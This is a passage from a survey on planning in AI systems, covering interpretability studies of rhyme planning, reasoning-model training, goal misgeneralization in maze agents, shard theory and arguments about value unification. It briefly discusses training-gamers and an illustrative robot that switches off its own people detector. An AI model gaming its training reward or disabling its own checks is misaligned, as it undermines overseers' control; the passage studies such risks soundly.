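The intervention also changed words in the middle of the line. To test whether these changes prepared for the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both the original and altered lines, then had the model complete each while they continued to push it toward the new rhyme. If the changes had prepared for that rhyme, the model should have produced it more often after the altered line, but it did so about equally often after both. The two largest models produced it slightly more often after the altered line, but there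 was little evidence of backward planning.

The larger models sometimes prepared short phrases. In one couplet, a feature for "night" became active early enough to help produce "in the night". The researchers then used such features to steer the models' continuations of simple children's stories. Even with the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10 percent of the continuations contained the target word, made sense and had wording adapted to fit that word.

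### Planning one task at a time

Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models acquire planning piecemeal. The mechanism for choosing an article differs from the one for rhyming, so a model that learns one does not thereby learn the other. Whether a model learns to plan for a task depends on its capacity, how complex and common the task is, and how much planning would reduce its training error. They suggest that backward planning is hard to learn, so models learn it only after exhausting simpler ways of reducing error. Teacher forcing may delay it further, because a model that fails to predict "an" still gets it from the training text. They expect more pressure to plan in reinforcement learning, where a model has to continue from its own mistakes.

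The results fit this account. The 8-billion-parameter model always chose "is" correctly but was less reliable with "an". In Spanish, no model chose the feminine article "la" more than 60 percent of the time when it was needed, and few planning features were active. But the researchers compared finished models, so they did not observe the order in which any one model learned these skills. Observing that order would require snapshots from throughout training, like those Bush and colleagues took of the Sokoban network.

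Training also affected performance among models of the same size. The main experiments used models with extra training to follow instructions. Versions without this training were slightly better at choosing "an" but never became good at choosing "is", even though they could do the arithmetic. Hanna and Ameisen point out that instruction training emphasises mathematics, while the article test is closer to ordinary text. A larger model may therefore have the capacity to plan for a word without having learned to do so.

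Nainani and colleagues found a similar mixture in Gemma-2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. It completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and the features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, which the researchers call improvisation. But on short programming problems, the model switched between improvising and planning, sometimes from one word to the next.

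One of these problems was to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each pair. The correct code has a comma after the list's name, then an instruction ending in "1", which stands for the second item. A feature for "1" was already active when the model wrote the comma, eight steps before it wrote the "1". Suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. So a model much smaller than 14 billion parameters can plan several steps ahead in code, although it improvises rhymes. The version without instruction training did equally well on the improvised cases but worse on those that involved planning.

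### Other model families

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more favourable conclusion after testing 23 models from four families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To switch a model from one rhyme to another, they averaged its activations over many lines ending in the new rhyme, subtracted the average for the old one, and added the difference at a single position near the end of another first line. In nearly every model, this produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed.

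Maar and colleagues also found signs of backward planning. They took second lines the models had written, removed the last word and hid the first line, so that only the remaining words could suggest an ending. The models supplied a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, and nearly as often for lines written after a push toward a different rhyme as for ordinary lines. For example, after a push toward words like "night", one model changed "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in a golden light". In a separate test with questions, pushing a model toward a different answer changed its choice between "a" and "an" in all 23 models. The researchers call this kind of planning universal, though weaker in small models.

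The tests may partly explain the difference from the Qwen study. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line visible and continued to push the model toward the new rhyme, which could have hidden a small effect of the wording. The 23-model study also measured changes in frequency over many sampled answers, so it could detect tendencies too weak to change a model's most likely answer.

In the 23-model study, planning scores rose with size, but so did the ability to rhyme. Larger models may plan better because they rhyme better, or the reverse. The study also found slight evidence that larger models are more likely to plan a specific word rather than just a rhyme. When the researchers tried to switch the last word between "night" and "light", which rhyme, they changed the word's probability by up to 20 percentage points in a 9-billion-parameter model and 50 points in a 27-billion-parameter model.

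Changing the last word of the first line would affect the rhyme even in a model that waits until the end of the second line to retrieve it. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, therefore compared the last word with the line break that follows it, where Haiku had stored its planned words. In 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters, they replaced the activations at each position with those from a prompt with a different rhyme. The table shows how often four of the larger models switched to that rhyme.

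| Model | Change at the last word | Change at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3 27B relied on rhyme information at the line break, which five attention heads around its thirtieth layer copied from the last word before the break. Probes could detect the upcoming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of every family, and they generally did so more accurately in larger models. Interventions showed that most of these models were not using the information at that position. Without the interventions, the probe results would have suggested that planning increases steadily with size.

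Size isn't enough to produce this mechanism. The Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma-3 27B and has 80 layers to Gemma's 62, so it does more computation for each word. Yet Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme at the line break in an older Gemma model with only 9 billion parameters. Something else about the Gemma models, perhaps their design or training data, must matter. But a model that doesn't store the rhyme at the line break may still plan, by repeatedly retrieving the rhyme from the last word before it and using that to choose words throughout the next line. Ma and Rui did not test for this, and they used only five pairs of prompts.

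### Planning across a whole story

A couplet gives a model only a few words to plan over. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for longer plans in 2,000 stories by four newer models with 24 to 32 billion parameters. They used another language model to divide each story into events, about 12 on average, and to label whether each event changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. They then trained probes to predict the labels of upcoming events from the activations at the end of the current event.

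The probes predicted events at least four steps ahead better than guesses based on the overall frequency of each label. But a story's text also gives clues about what will happen. Compared with predictors trained on the text alone, the probes were clearly better only for the next event. Most of the information in the activations about later events could therefore come from the story so far, without any plan. The four models are too close in size to show whether larger ones look further ahead.

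The researchers also tried to change the events. In the OLMo model, they pushed the activations along the direction a probe had found for events that change relationships. Strong pushes made these events more or less common, as intended, but also made some of the writing worse. A smaller trial in Gemma, where the probes had been most accurate, had no comparable effect. The OLMo result is limited evidence of planning because the researchers pushed at every word, so the model could have changed each event as it wrote it, without having chosen any in advance.

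## Planning written out by reasoning models

A language model that has to choose "an" before "accountant" must plan in its activations, but a reasoning model, which developers train to write intermediate steps before answering, can also put a plan into words. Each token (a word or part of a word) passes through a fixed number of layers, so a long calculation may not fit into a single pass. If the model writes down an intermediate result, it can use that result in later passes. The length of the text is therefore a rough measure of test-time compute, but not of planning.

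### Rewarding only the answer

The best-documented early case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek took a model trained only to predict text and trained it further by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check, such as maths and coding problems. It used a template to instruct the model to reason first and then answer, with markers around each part. The reward gave equal weight to answering correctly and using the markers, and did not depend on the quality of the reasoning.

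The model wrote 16 responses to each question, and training compared them with one another:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four of the 16 responses are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct response then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes everything in a response more likely if the response's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Checking earlier steps therefore becomes more common if responses that include such checks are right more often. If all 16 responses are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from comparing them.

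Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its responses grew steadily longer, and it used words such as "mistake", "check" and "however" five to seven times as often. It almost never used "wait" early in training, but used it much more often after step 8,000.

The training setup and data may have contributed to these behaviours, which DeepSeek says the model developed on its own. Both response length and accuracy jumped when the researchers doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200. The original model had also been trained on a great deal of worked mathematics and code, along with some web pages containing answers by OpenAI's models, so its training data probably included many examples of checking and backtracking before reinforcement learning began.

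### A few decisive words

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied which changes from reinforcement learning matter in a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B. Training raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 percent and doubled the length of its responses. The researchers then had the original model write while the trained model ran alongside it, and they inserted the trained model's choice wherever the two preferred different next tokens. This changed only about 4 percent of tokens.

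| Response written by | Correct on one try (%) |
|---|---|
| Original model | 10.0 |
| Original model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2 |
| Original model, with the trained model's choices inserted | 18.4 |
| Trained model | 19.3 |
| Original model, forced to write "Wait" at fixed cues | 4.5 |

The trained model usually begins with "Alright", and inserting this word alone recovered about a third of the improvement. Forcing "Wait" made results worse, even though the trained model uses it nearly six times per response, so a pause to check seems to help only in the right place. But pauses can't be the whole explanation, because about three-quarters of the insertions in the successful responses that the researchers examined were ordinary changes of wording. A small change can also redirect the rest of a response. With the insertions, the original model wrote responses nearly as long as the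 trained model's.

### Search, calculation and repetition

Working through a calculation counts as planning only if the model also compares alternatives. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for such comparisons by cutting off a model's reasoning after each sentence and forcing it to answer. They tested three open models on maths, logic and science problems. On competition maths, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b usually had no confident answer at first. In many responses it then became confident in one or more answers that it later dropped. These responses were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer. Separate attempts at the same problem tended to go through the same dropped answers. This is good evidence that some of the text is a search, though the model tries possibilities one after another rather than building a tree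 as AlphaZero does.

The final answer usually appeared suddenly, often after a single sentence. After that, the forced answer hardly changed, even when the model went on to question and recheck it. A Gemma model reached this point after 13 to 23 percent of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 percent.

To test whether the written steps cause the answer, Scalena and colleagues changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME problems. When they changed a fifth of the numbers before the model had settled on an answer, it kept its answer in 61 percent of runs. When they changed a fifth of the later numbers, it kept its answer in 95 percent. The early steps therefore affect the answer, though the comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. When the researchers changed the early numbers, they also removed the later text, where the model might have caught the error. The later text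 also has some effect, since changing half of its numbers altered the answer in 28 percent of runs.

These results mostly concern correct answers, and wrong answers may develop differently. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that models that answer incorrectly rarely settle on the wrong answer from the start, and that the reasoning model it examined went wrong gradually more often than suddenly.

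Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, found even more unnecessary text. In correct responses from four reasoning models, they looked for the earliest step after which the model could already give the right answer. On two sets of maths problems, 61 to 93 percent of the steps came after that point. On the hardest level of the harder set, the share was still 46 to 85 percent. The figures are higher partly because Zhai and colleagues, unlike Scalena and colleagues, included problems that a model could solve with no reasoning. Their method also counts a lucky early guess as a solution.

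Zhai and colleagues then gave the same partial reasoning to GPT-4o mini, which does not produce long reasoning of its own. By this measure, only 31 to 60 percent of the steps were unnecessary. The share may be lower because GPT-4o mini is worse at maths, or because the reasoning models had worked out more in their activations than they had written down.

Much of the extra text is checking. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) classified the steps of four reasoning models and found that verification and revision far outnumbered steps such as breaking a problem into parts. More than 90 percent of revisions either confirmed a correct answer or failed to fix a wrong one. *Thought Anchors* (2025) measured each sentence's influence by replacing it with one of different meaning and generating the rest of the response 100 times. The most influential sentences typically set out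 a plan or reconsidered an earlier step. A small amount of written planning can therefore strongly influence a long response.

### Deciding how long to think

Some of the brain models of arbitration count the time or effort that planning takes, but R1-Zero's reward included no such cost. Zhai and colleagues prove that if only the correctness of the answer counts, no finite average amount of thinking is optimal. This can hold only where further thinking doesn't reduce accuracy, since otherwise the reward itself would favour stopping. Their remedy is to subtract a price for length:

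reward = correctness − λ × length

If λ is 0.00001 per token, another 1,000 tokens add a penalty of 0.01, so they are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than one percentage point.

Reasoning models write more on harder problems even when longer outputs aren't penalized. DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, used fewer than 100 tokens for "1+1=?", fewer than 7,000 for the easier problems from a set of maths contests and more than 18,000 for the hardest. *GIM* (2026) found that the number of tokens rose roughly exponentially with difficulty in nearly every model it tested. Harder problems tend to have longer solutions, so some of this increase may not involve any decision about how long to think.

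Reasoning models still allocate their thinking poorly on both easy and hard problems. On 500 competition problems, *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that the best token budget ranged from about 1,000 at the easiest level to 7,500 at the hardest. A 32-billion-parameter version of R1 was right 54 percent of the time when it wrote 6,000 to 8,000 tokens, but only 47 percent when it wrote 12,000 to 16,000. Accuracy fell almost as much when the researchers forced the model to keep going, so the tendency of difficult problems to produce long responses probably doesn't explain most of the decline. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), which used questions from a national exam, found that extra thinking could be decisive on hard questions but led models to get some easier ones wrong.

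On hard problems, a model may abandon an approach too early and still write just as much. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a study in which wrong responses were 225 percent longer than correct ones and switched approach 418 percent more often. That is about 60 percent more switches for the same amount of text. The models may have abandoned good approaches, or they may have switched because nothing was working. People seem to respond to difficulty differently. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) notes that models also tend to write longer responses to problems that take people longer, but finds that people are more inclined to stop trying when a problem is hard.

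The first word can also affect how much a model thinks. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), starting with "Okay" or "Alright" made models check and backtrack more, which improved their maths. Without a set first word, they backtracked too much on factual questions and too little on arithmetic with unusual rules. The decision to plan looks partly like a habit in these models, as Kool and colleagues suggested it is in people.

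### Effort settings and visual perception

An effort setting often lets users choose how much a model thinks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) compared these settings on 544 questions that people find easy. The questions come in groups of four similar versions. To pass a group, a model must give 16 correct answers, four for each version. The table shows the percentage of groups that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed.

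| Type of question | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Maths and following rules | 55.1 | 97.5 |
| Vision | 66.8 | 69.9 |
| All questions | 63.1 | 80.5 |

The strict measure magnifies small differences in accuracy. If every answer had the same independent chance of being right, the drop in maths would mean that accuracy per answer fell from about 99.8 to 96.3 percent. Even so, extra thinking helped far less with vision than with maths. A model can recheck written symbols step by step, but if it has misread a picture, further reasoning in words may just build on the mistake. Across 18 models, perception errors accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers.

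A little thinking often provided most of the benefit, though models differed widely. Gemini 3.6 Flash passed 8.0 percent of groups with no thinking and 44.7 percent at high effort, and low effort achieved 78 percent of that gain. Gemini 4 Neon did about as well at low effort as at its highest setting, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 18 to 20 points lower at low effort. At its highest setting, Astra had the best score, 92.4 percent, with an average of 204 thinking tokens per question, compared with 9,852 for Neon. The best model on easy questions was therefore not the one that reported the most thinking, although companies count these tokens differently.

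### Answering without written steps

Developers can also train reasoning models to answer directly. *When2Think* (2026) trained a model to choose between a direct answer and written reasoning. On the easiest competition problems, the average response fell from 1,199 to 619 tokens, and 95.8 percent of answers were correct. The model may have amortized its reasoning, or it may have learned to leave out steps it never needed. *DyCon* (2026) supports the second explanation. It made existing reasoning models skip their written thinking, which reduced the number of tokens by up to 64 percent and lowered accuracy much less on simple problems than on hard ones.

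DeepSeek trained smaller models to write out reasoning steps, using about 800,000 examples, including some 600,000 of successful reasoning. These models learn to reproduce a search in words, unlike AlphaZero's network, which learns the result of a search.

Newer models can also solve more problems without writing any steps. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) gave models 907 fairly easy competition problems and made them answer immediately. He also tried repeating each problem five times in the prompt, which gave the models more tokens to process but no new information.

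| Model | Immediate answer (% correct) | Problem repeated (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 9.7 | 10.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.2 | 22.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.2 | 35.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0 | 42.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2 | 51.2 |

Meaningless text worked almost as well. Opus 4.5 reached 51 percent after the numbers from 1 to 300 or a passage of dummy Latin, and 50 percent after a row of dots. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that two earlier models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from such filler. Filler also hurt a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, on generated arithmetic problems. It lowered accuracy from 53 to 32 percent, while repetition raised it to 68 percent.

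Filler lets a model do more calculations in parallel. But it carries no written result from one pass to the next, so it can't extend a chain of dependent steps the way written reasoning can. This may be why the gain from filler is modest. With up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6 percent of the same problems.

In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon*, Greenblatt estimated that Opus 4.5 could immediately solve half of the problems that would take a strong high-school competitor 3.5 minutes, and that this time had been doubling every nine months. Opus 4.5 also estimated the human times. More recently, Kelly and colleagues tested Gemini 4 Argon at low effort, with no reported thinking tokens. It passed 57 or 58 percent of their groups, compared with 8.0 percent for Gemini 3.6 Flash without thinking. Argon could still write steps in its visible answer, and the two models may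 differ in size as well as training.

A model that answers without written steps may not be acting from habit. It can't have stored the answer to every generated arithmetic problem, so it must do some of the calculation in its activations. More training may move planning from written steps into the activations, and may also replace planning with habit.

### Created or drawn out?

Reinforcement learning may only make a model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school maths problems that a small model solved only after reinforcement learning, and found that the original model could solve all of them when given 64 tries. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern on harder problems. With 256 tries, Qwen3-4B solved 61.6 percent of the AIME problems before reinforcement learning and 61.4 percent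 after it. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) also found that training changed a model's outputs without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

Success after many tries may overstate what the original model could do. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 23 percent of the problems in 256 tries. If a model needs that many attempts, someone must also pick out the correct one. A model that reliably finds a good line of reasoning on the first try plans better than the original, even if the original could already produce every step.

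Some evidence suggests that training also creates something new. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features with no measurable link to reasoning early in reinforcement learning but a clear one by the end, though the original model might already have had these features and used them for something else. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* attributes most of the early gain to better formatting, but finds a modest improvement in reasoning after longer training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that models can exceed their original limits if training presents problems in a suitable order.

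Reinforcement learning most likely both draws out abilities the model already has and creates new ones, with drawing out accounting for most of the gain in short training runs. Pretraining supplies calculation, checking and backtracking, and reinforcement learning mainly teaches the model when to use them. The evidence that reinforcement learning only draws out existing abilities comes mostly from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so longer training of much larger models could create more new ones.

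## Whether planning turns context-bound values into goals

Every planner, including a reasoning model that compares possible answers, needs some standard for preferring one option to another. That standard can be one consolidated goal or can change with the context. Experiments on small game-playing networks show how values can become tied to contexts, and several theories disagree about whether planning eventually replaces such values.

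### Skilled pursuit of the wrong thing

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks on simple video games, then separated the reward from something that had always accompanied it in training. In CoinRun, a character avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the character still avoided the obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call it goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but appears to pursue something other than the reward.

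The researchers expect this when a proxy is correlated with the reward in training and is easier to learn or comes up more often. In another game, the agent used keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening chests. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When that ratio was reversed, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless. In a third game, the agent was trained with a yellow line as the reward. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem in 89 percent of the cases the researchers counted. That isn't clearly a mistake, because the training reward had never distinguished colour from shape.

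When 2 percent of CoinRun's training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent pursued the coin far more reliably. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find coins anywhere. Both improvements came from more varied training levels, without a larger network or more thinking time.

### The cheese and the corner

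*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to guide a mouse to cheese. The network has 3.5 million parameters and trained for 200 million steps, always with the cheese in the five-by-five area at the top right of the maze. When the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse went to it in some mazes, headed for the top-right corner in others, and reached neither in a few.

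The researchers collected 5,239 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner divided at some point and the cheese lay outside the area where it was placed during training. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model was right 82.4 percent of the time using three distances: the straight line from the cheese to the corner, the straight line from the dividing point to the cheese, and the number of steps from that point to the cheese.

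The mouse was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps needed to reach it. An agent that worked out the effort of each route would count only steps, because walls can make nearby cheese a long walk away. The result looks more like a tendency triggered by seeing cheese nearby. The researchers found mostly similar patterns in more than a dozen networks trained with cheese in different areas.

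About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 map of the maze, and 11 of them visibly mark where the cheese is. The researchers replaced the activations in these 11 channels with ones from another maze. This changed the most likely move at the dividing point in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not only, through the cheese's location.

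Changing a single activation out of 32,768 could redirect the mouse. When the researchers set one point in channel 55 to a high value, the mouse often walked toward the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this control, they took the probability of each correct step along a path and computed the geometric mean:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

A path's score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of its steps, so a three-step path with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 scores 0.6. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. This control is quite limited, since at a score of 0.65 the mouse has only about a 1 percent chance of walking a ten-step path without a wrong move. The edits worked best near the mouse's usual route to the top right. Moving real cheese worked better than any of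 the edits, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

The researchers also ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese and took the difference in its activations. Subtracting this "cheese vector" made moves toward the cheese much less likely, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner drew the mouse toward the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the mouse away. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the corner vector produced both effects. They conclude that the network has several context-dependent goals, each stored in more than one place.

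### Can any policy be divided this way?

An observer could divide almost any agent's behaviour into fragments like these. Even an agent with one goal turns left in some places and right in others, and each turn could be called a separate tendency. It is just as easy to describe behaviour as the pursuit of a single goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) points out that even a bottle cap can be described as pursuing an objective, that of behaving like a bottle cap.

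The mouse's choices might also come from a single fixed trade-off:

score = a × closeness to cheese + b × closeness to corner

An agent with this score would take nearby cheese and ignore distant cheese without changing goals. The interventions show that the cheese and the corner influence the mouse partly through separate routes, but a formula with two terms could also produce that. So the evidence is good for separate influences but weaker for separate goals.

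A stricter test is whether the agent ranks the same outcomes differently in different contexts. If the agent, wherever it is, prefers a short walk to the cheese over a long walk to the corner, it may have one goal with two parts. If an irrelevant cue reverses that preference, it doesn't have a consistent ranking.

It is also unclear whether the maze network plans. Langosco and colleagues trained it by model-free learning, without a built-in search procedure, and Mini and colleagues studied its goals but did not look for representations of future moves. The Sokoban network does plan, but researchers haven't tested it with conflicting values. Neither network has yet provided evidence about how planning affects conflicting values, which the theories disagree about.

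### Heuristics that put planning to use

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who also supervised the maze study, developed shard theory to explain human values. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from an AI research centre where Turner worked, describes values as influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts. Reward creates them by strengthening the thoughts that led to it. If seeing a friend smile is rewarding, a person becomes more likely to think of meeting that friend. Pope and Turner call these contextual value heuristics shards, and explain their development with a baby that likes juice:

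1. The baby grabs some juice and tastes sugar. The reward strengthens the tendency to grab juice when it is in view.
2. Meanwhile, the baby is learning a model of its surroundings. One day it turns around, finds juice there and drinks it. The reward strengthens turning around whenever the baby's model places juice behind it, so the tendency now responds to juice the baby can't see.
3. The baby learns to predict what its own movements will do and begins to make simple plans. Reward strengthens this planning because it leads to juice, company and other things the baby already pursues.
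4. Several heuristics now affect each plan. Pope and Turner compare this to bidding, in which each heuristic makes plans of a certain kind more likely.

On this account, the baby plans in order to get juice and need not want reward itself. Planning begins as a tool of many values and can remain one. But under shard theory, some values can also grow at the expense of others. A person who cares about health may plan a route that avoids the sweet shop. Their liking for sweets then leads to action and reward less often, so it weakens. A value that guides planning in many contexts has an advantage over one triggered only by what is in front of the agent. *Shard Theory*, an online overview, adds that large networks could contain shards intelligent enough to negotiate with one another.

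In shard theory, the order of experiences matters, and there is some evidence for this in artificial agents. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on one or more tasks in sequence, using more than 100 training programmes, and tested them in over 250 new environments. Goals learned early could persist and influence those learned later. Other theories could also account for this result. Shard theory is hard to test directly because it has no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a network.

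### A planner that takes control

Thane Ruthenis, in *Value Formation*, also starts with an agent full of heuristics but argues that a planner will eventually take over from them. The argument has six steps:

1. Training gives the agent heuristics that together earn a fair amount of reward, perhaps half of what is possible.
2. The environment is too complex for fixed heuristics, so training adds a general planner. Given a model of the world and a desired state, it finds actions that bring that state about.
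3. Training can't simply aim the planner at the reward. The agent may have no concept of the reward, and bypassing the heuristics would throw away the skills they contain. At first, then, the heuristics decide which problems the planner works on.
4. The planner can't use those skills flexibly, because they aren't part of the world model. It therefore studies when each heuristic becomes active and what it tends to achieve, and infers a goal behind it.
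5. The planner combines these goals. If two of them usually serve some third thing, it pursues that directly and drops the originals.
6. The combined goals work better in unfamiliar situations, so training gives the planner more control. The heuristics become information for it to use.

Ruthenis illustrates the fifth step with a man who grew up loving expensive cars and silk pillows. He decides that he really values status, and would now happily trade both for yachts and champagne. The order of events can affect the result. Someone who enjoys pictures of spiders and facts about them might conclude "I like spiders", then move to a country full of spiders and discover a fear of them. If all three reactions had been equally active from the start, the conclusion might have been more mixed. Ruthenis accepts that the process may end with a short list of values instead of a single goal, and expects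 even a single goal to differ from the training reward.

The main reply is that there is no clear reason the heuristics would lose control. If planning developed because the heuristics used it, a better planner should serve them better. An agent that values people's lives would favour plans in which people live, and would therefore oppose any plan to replace that value with something more abstract. The planner might well study the heuristics, but only to serve them.

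Ruthenis answers that an agent that frequently switches between values works against itself, and that consulting a long list of them is slow. An agent with a unified goal could also work out new heuristics whenever it needed them. This is a good argument that such an agent would perform well, but a weaker one that training would produce it. By Ruthenis's own account, training makes only small changes that help immediately, so every step toward the unified agent would have to improve performance.

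### When training favours search

Hubinger and colleagues ask an earlier question: when would training produce a network that searches for good options at all? (Hubinger also originated the idea behind the cheese maze, according to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025).) Their answer depends mostly on how varied the agent's tasks are. They suppose that training has a limited amount of optimization power, P, which measures how many times it can halve the set of possible policies. Training can use some of it to give the agent a search ability of x, which takes f(x). It has to divide the rest among N situations that each need a different policy. The best x is the one that maximises

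(P − f(x)) / N + x

The first term is what ready-made heuristics contribute in each situation. The second is what search contributes, and the agent can use all of it in whatever situation it meets. As an invented example, let P be 10,000 and f(x) be x²:

| Number of situations | Best search ability | Contribution of heuristics |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 |

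More variety favours planning here, but more training compute doesn't always. With 100 situations, raising P to 100,000 leaves the best search ability at 50 and increases the contribution of heuristics from 75 to 975. With 1,000 situations, the same increase raises the best search ability from 100 to about 316. Extra training therefore improves search up to a level set by the variety of the agent's tasks, and after that improves only its habits. Test-time compute, by contrast, limits how much search the agent can carry out.

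Model size also has opposing effects on whether a network learns to search. A compact search procedure may be the best use of a small network's parameters, but a larger network is more likely to have room for one.

Hubinger and colleagues give several reasons why training might not produce search. Simple rules are enough for a game like tic-tac-toe. Developers in 2019 typically used far more compute to train a model than to run it, which favours learning good heuristics during training over searching at run time. Penalties on running time also favour heuristics. Training may also fail to produce search if most of the procedure has to be in place before it improves performance. Training overcame that last obstacle in the Sokoban network, at least on a puzzle suited to search.

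Even a network that searches might not have a unified goal. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they assume search is enough to produce coherent objectives. They consider the assumption reasonable but not clearly true, and call for further work on it.

### Turning many values into simpler ones

Richard Ngo, in *Value systematization*, suggests another way to cross that gap. An agent may come to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one, much as physicists now treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity. Ngo's clearest human example is utilitarianism, which replaces many moral intuitions with the aim of maximising welfare. A person who once valued honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian and start lying whenever it was useful. Ngo thinks discussions of shards overlook the possibility that a new value can leave some of the old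 ones with almost no influence.

Simplicity competes with conservatism, the tendency to keep existing values. Neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, but training changes them gradually, which helps preserve what they have already learned. Values can also become narrower. If an AI that values resources in general is trained only in environments where money is the sole resource, it may end up valuing just money.

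Ngo expects early human-level AI to be more conservative than people, because human brains have less capacity and less data than artificial networks and so have more need for simple values. If he is right, larger models would be under less pressure to unify their values, even though they might be better at working out how.

A commenter who once sketched a nearly identical model, but has since moved away from it, objects that an agent has no reason to make this change. An agent that values three things for their own sake might find a simpler value that covers all three a convenient guide, but that wouldn't give it a reason to stop caring about the original three. Ngo replies that the original values often don't settle what to do when they conflict, and that a capable mind would want to correct this. That explains why an agent would look for a way to settle conflicts, but it could do so with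 a list of exceptions, as people often do, and keep its old values.

Redwood Research's *How training-gamers might function (and win)* models how higher-level goals, explicit reasoning and learned heuristics relate in capable agents. A training-gamer is an AI that works out what its training rewards and tries to get that reward. In principle, an agent with all three parts could have one overall goal and still make most of its choices by habit.

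### One planner with two values

The disputed claim is that if planning is useful, it must serve one goal. A delivery robot with an excellent planner might value only speed in the loading bay. When it sees people, it might also value keeping its distance, and count each close pass as equivalent to three extra minutes. It could take a four-minute route with three close passes or a seven-minute route with none.

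| Route | Score in the loading bay | Score when people are in view |
|---|---|---|
| Short | −4 | −4 − 9 = −13 |
| Long | −7 | −7 |

The robot prefers the short route in the bay and the long one when it sees people. It predicts the same outcomes in both cases but ranks them differently, so it has no consolidated goal. More search might improve its plans without merging these values. For example, if it found a six-minute route with no close passes, it would use that route when people were in view but still choose the short one in the bay.

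The two values can also interfere with each other. Suppose the robot knows only the original routes and sets off on the short one. After two minutes it sees the crowd, turns back and takes the long route. The trip lasts 2 + 2 + 7 = 11 minutes, which is worse by both standards than taking the long route from the beginning. A planner that could predict its own reactions could avoid this in three ways:

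- It could take the long route from the start because it expects to turn back otherwise. It would keep both values.
- It could switch off its people detector before leaving and arrive in four minutes. Speed would then control the whole trip.
- It could use the second score everywhere, including in the bay. It would then have a single goal that combined both values.

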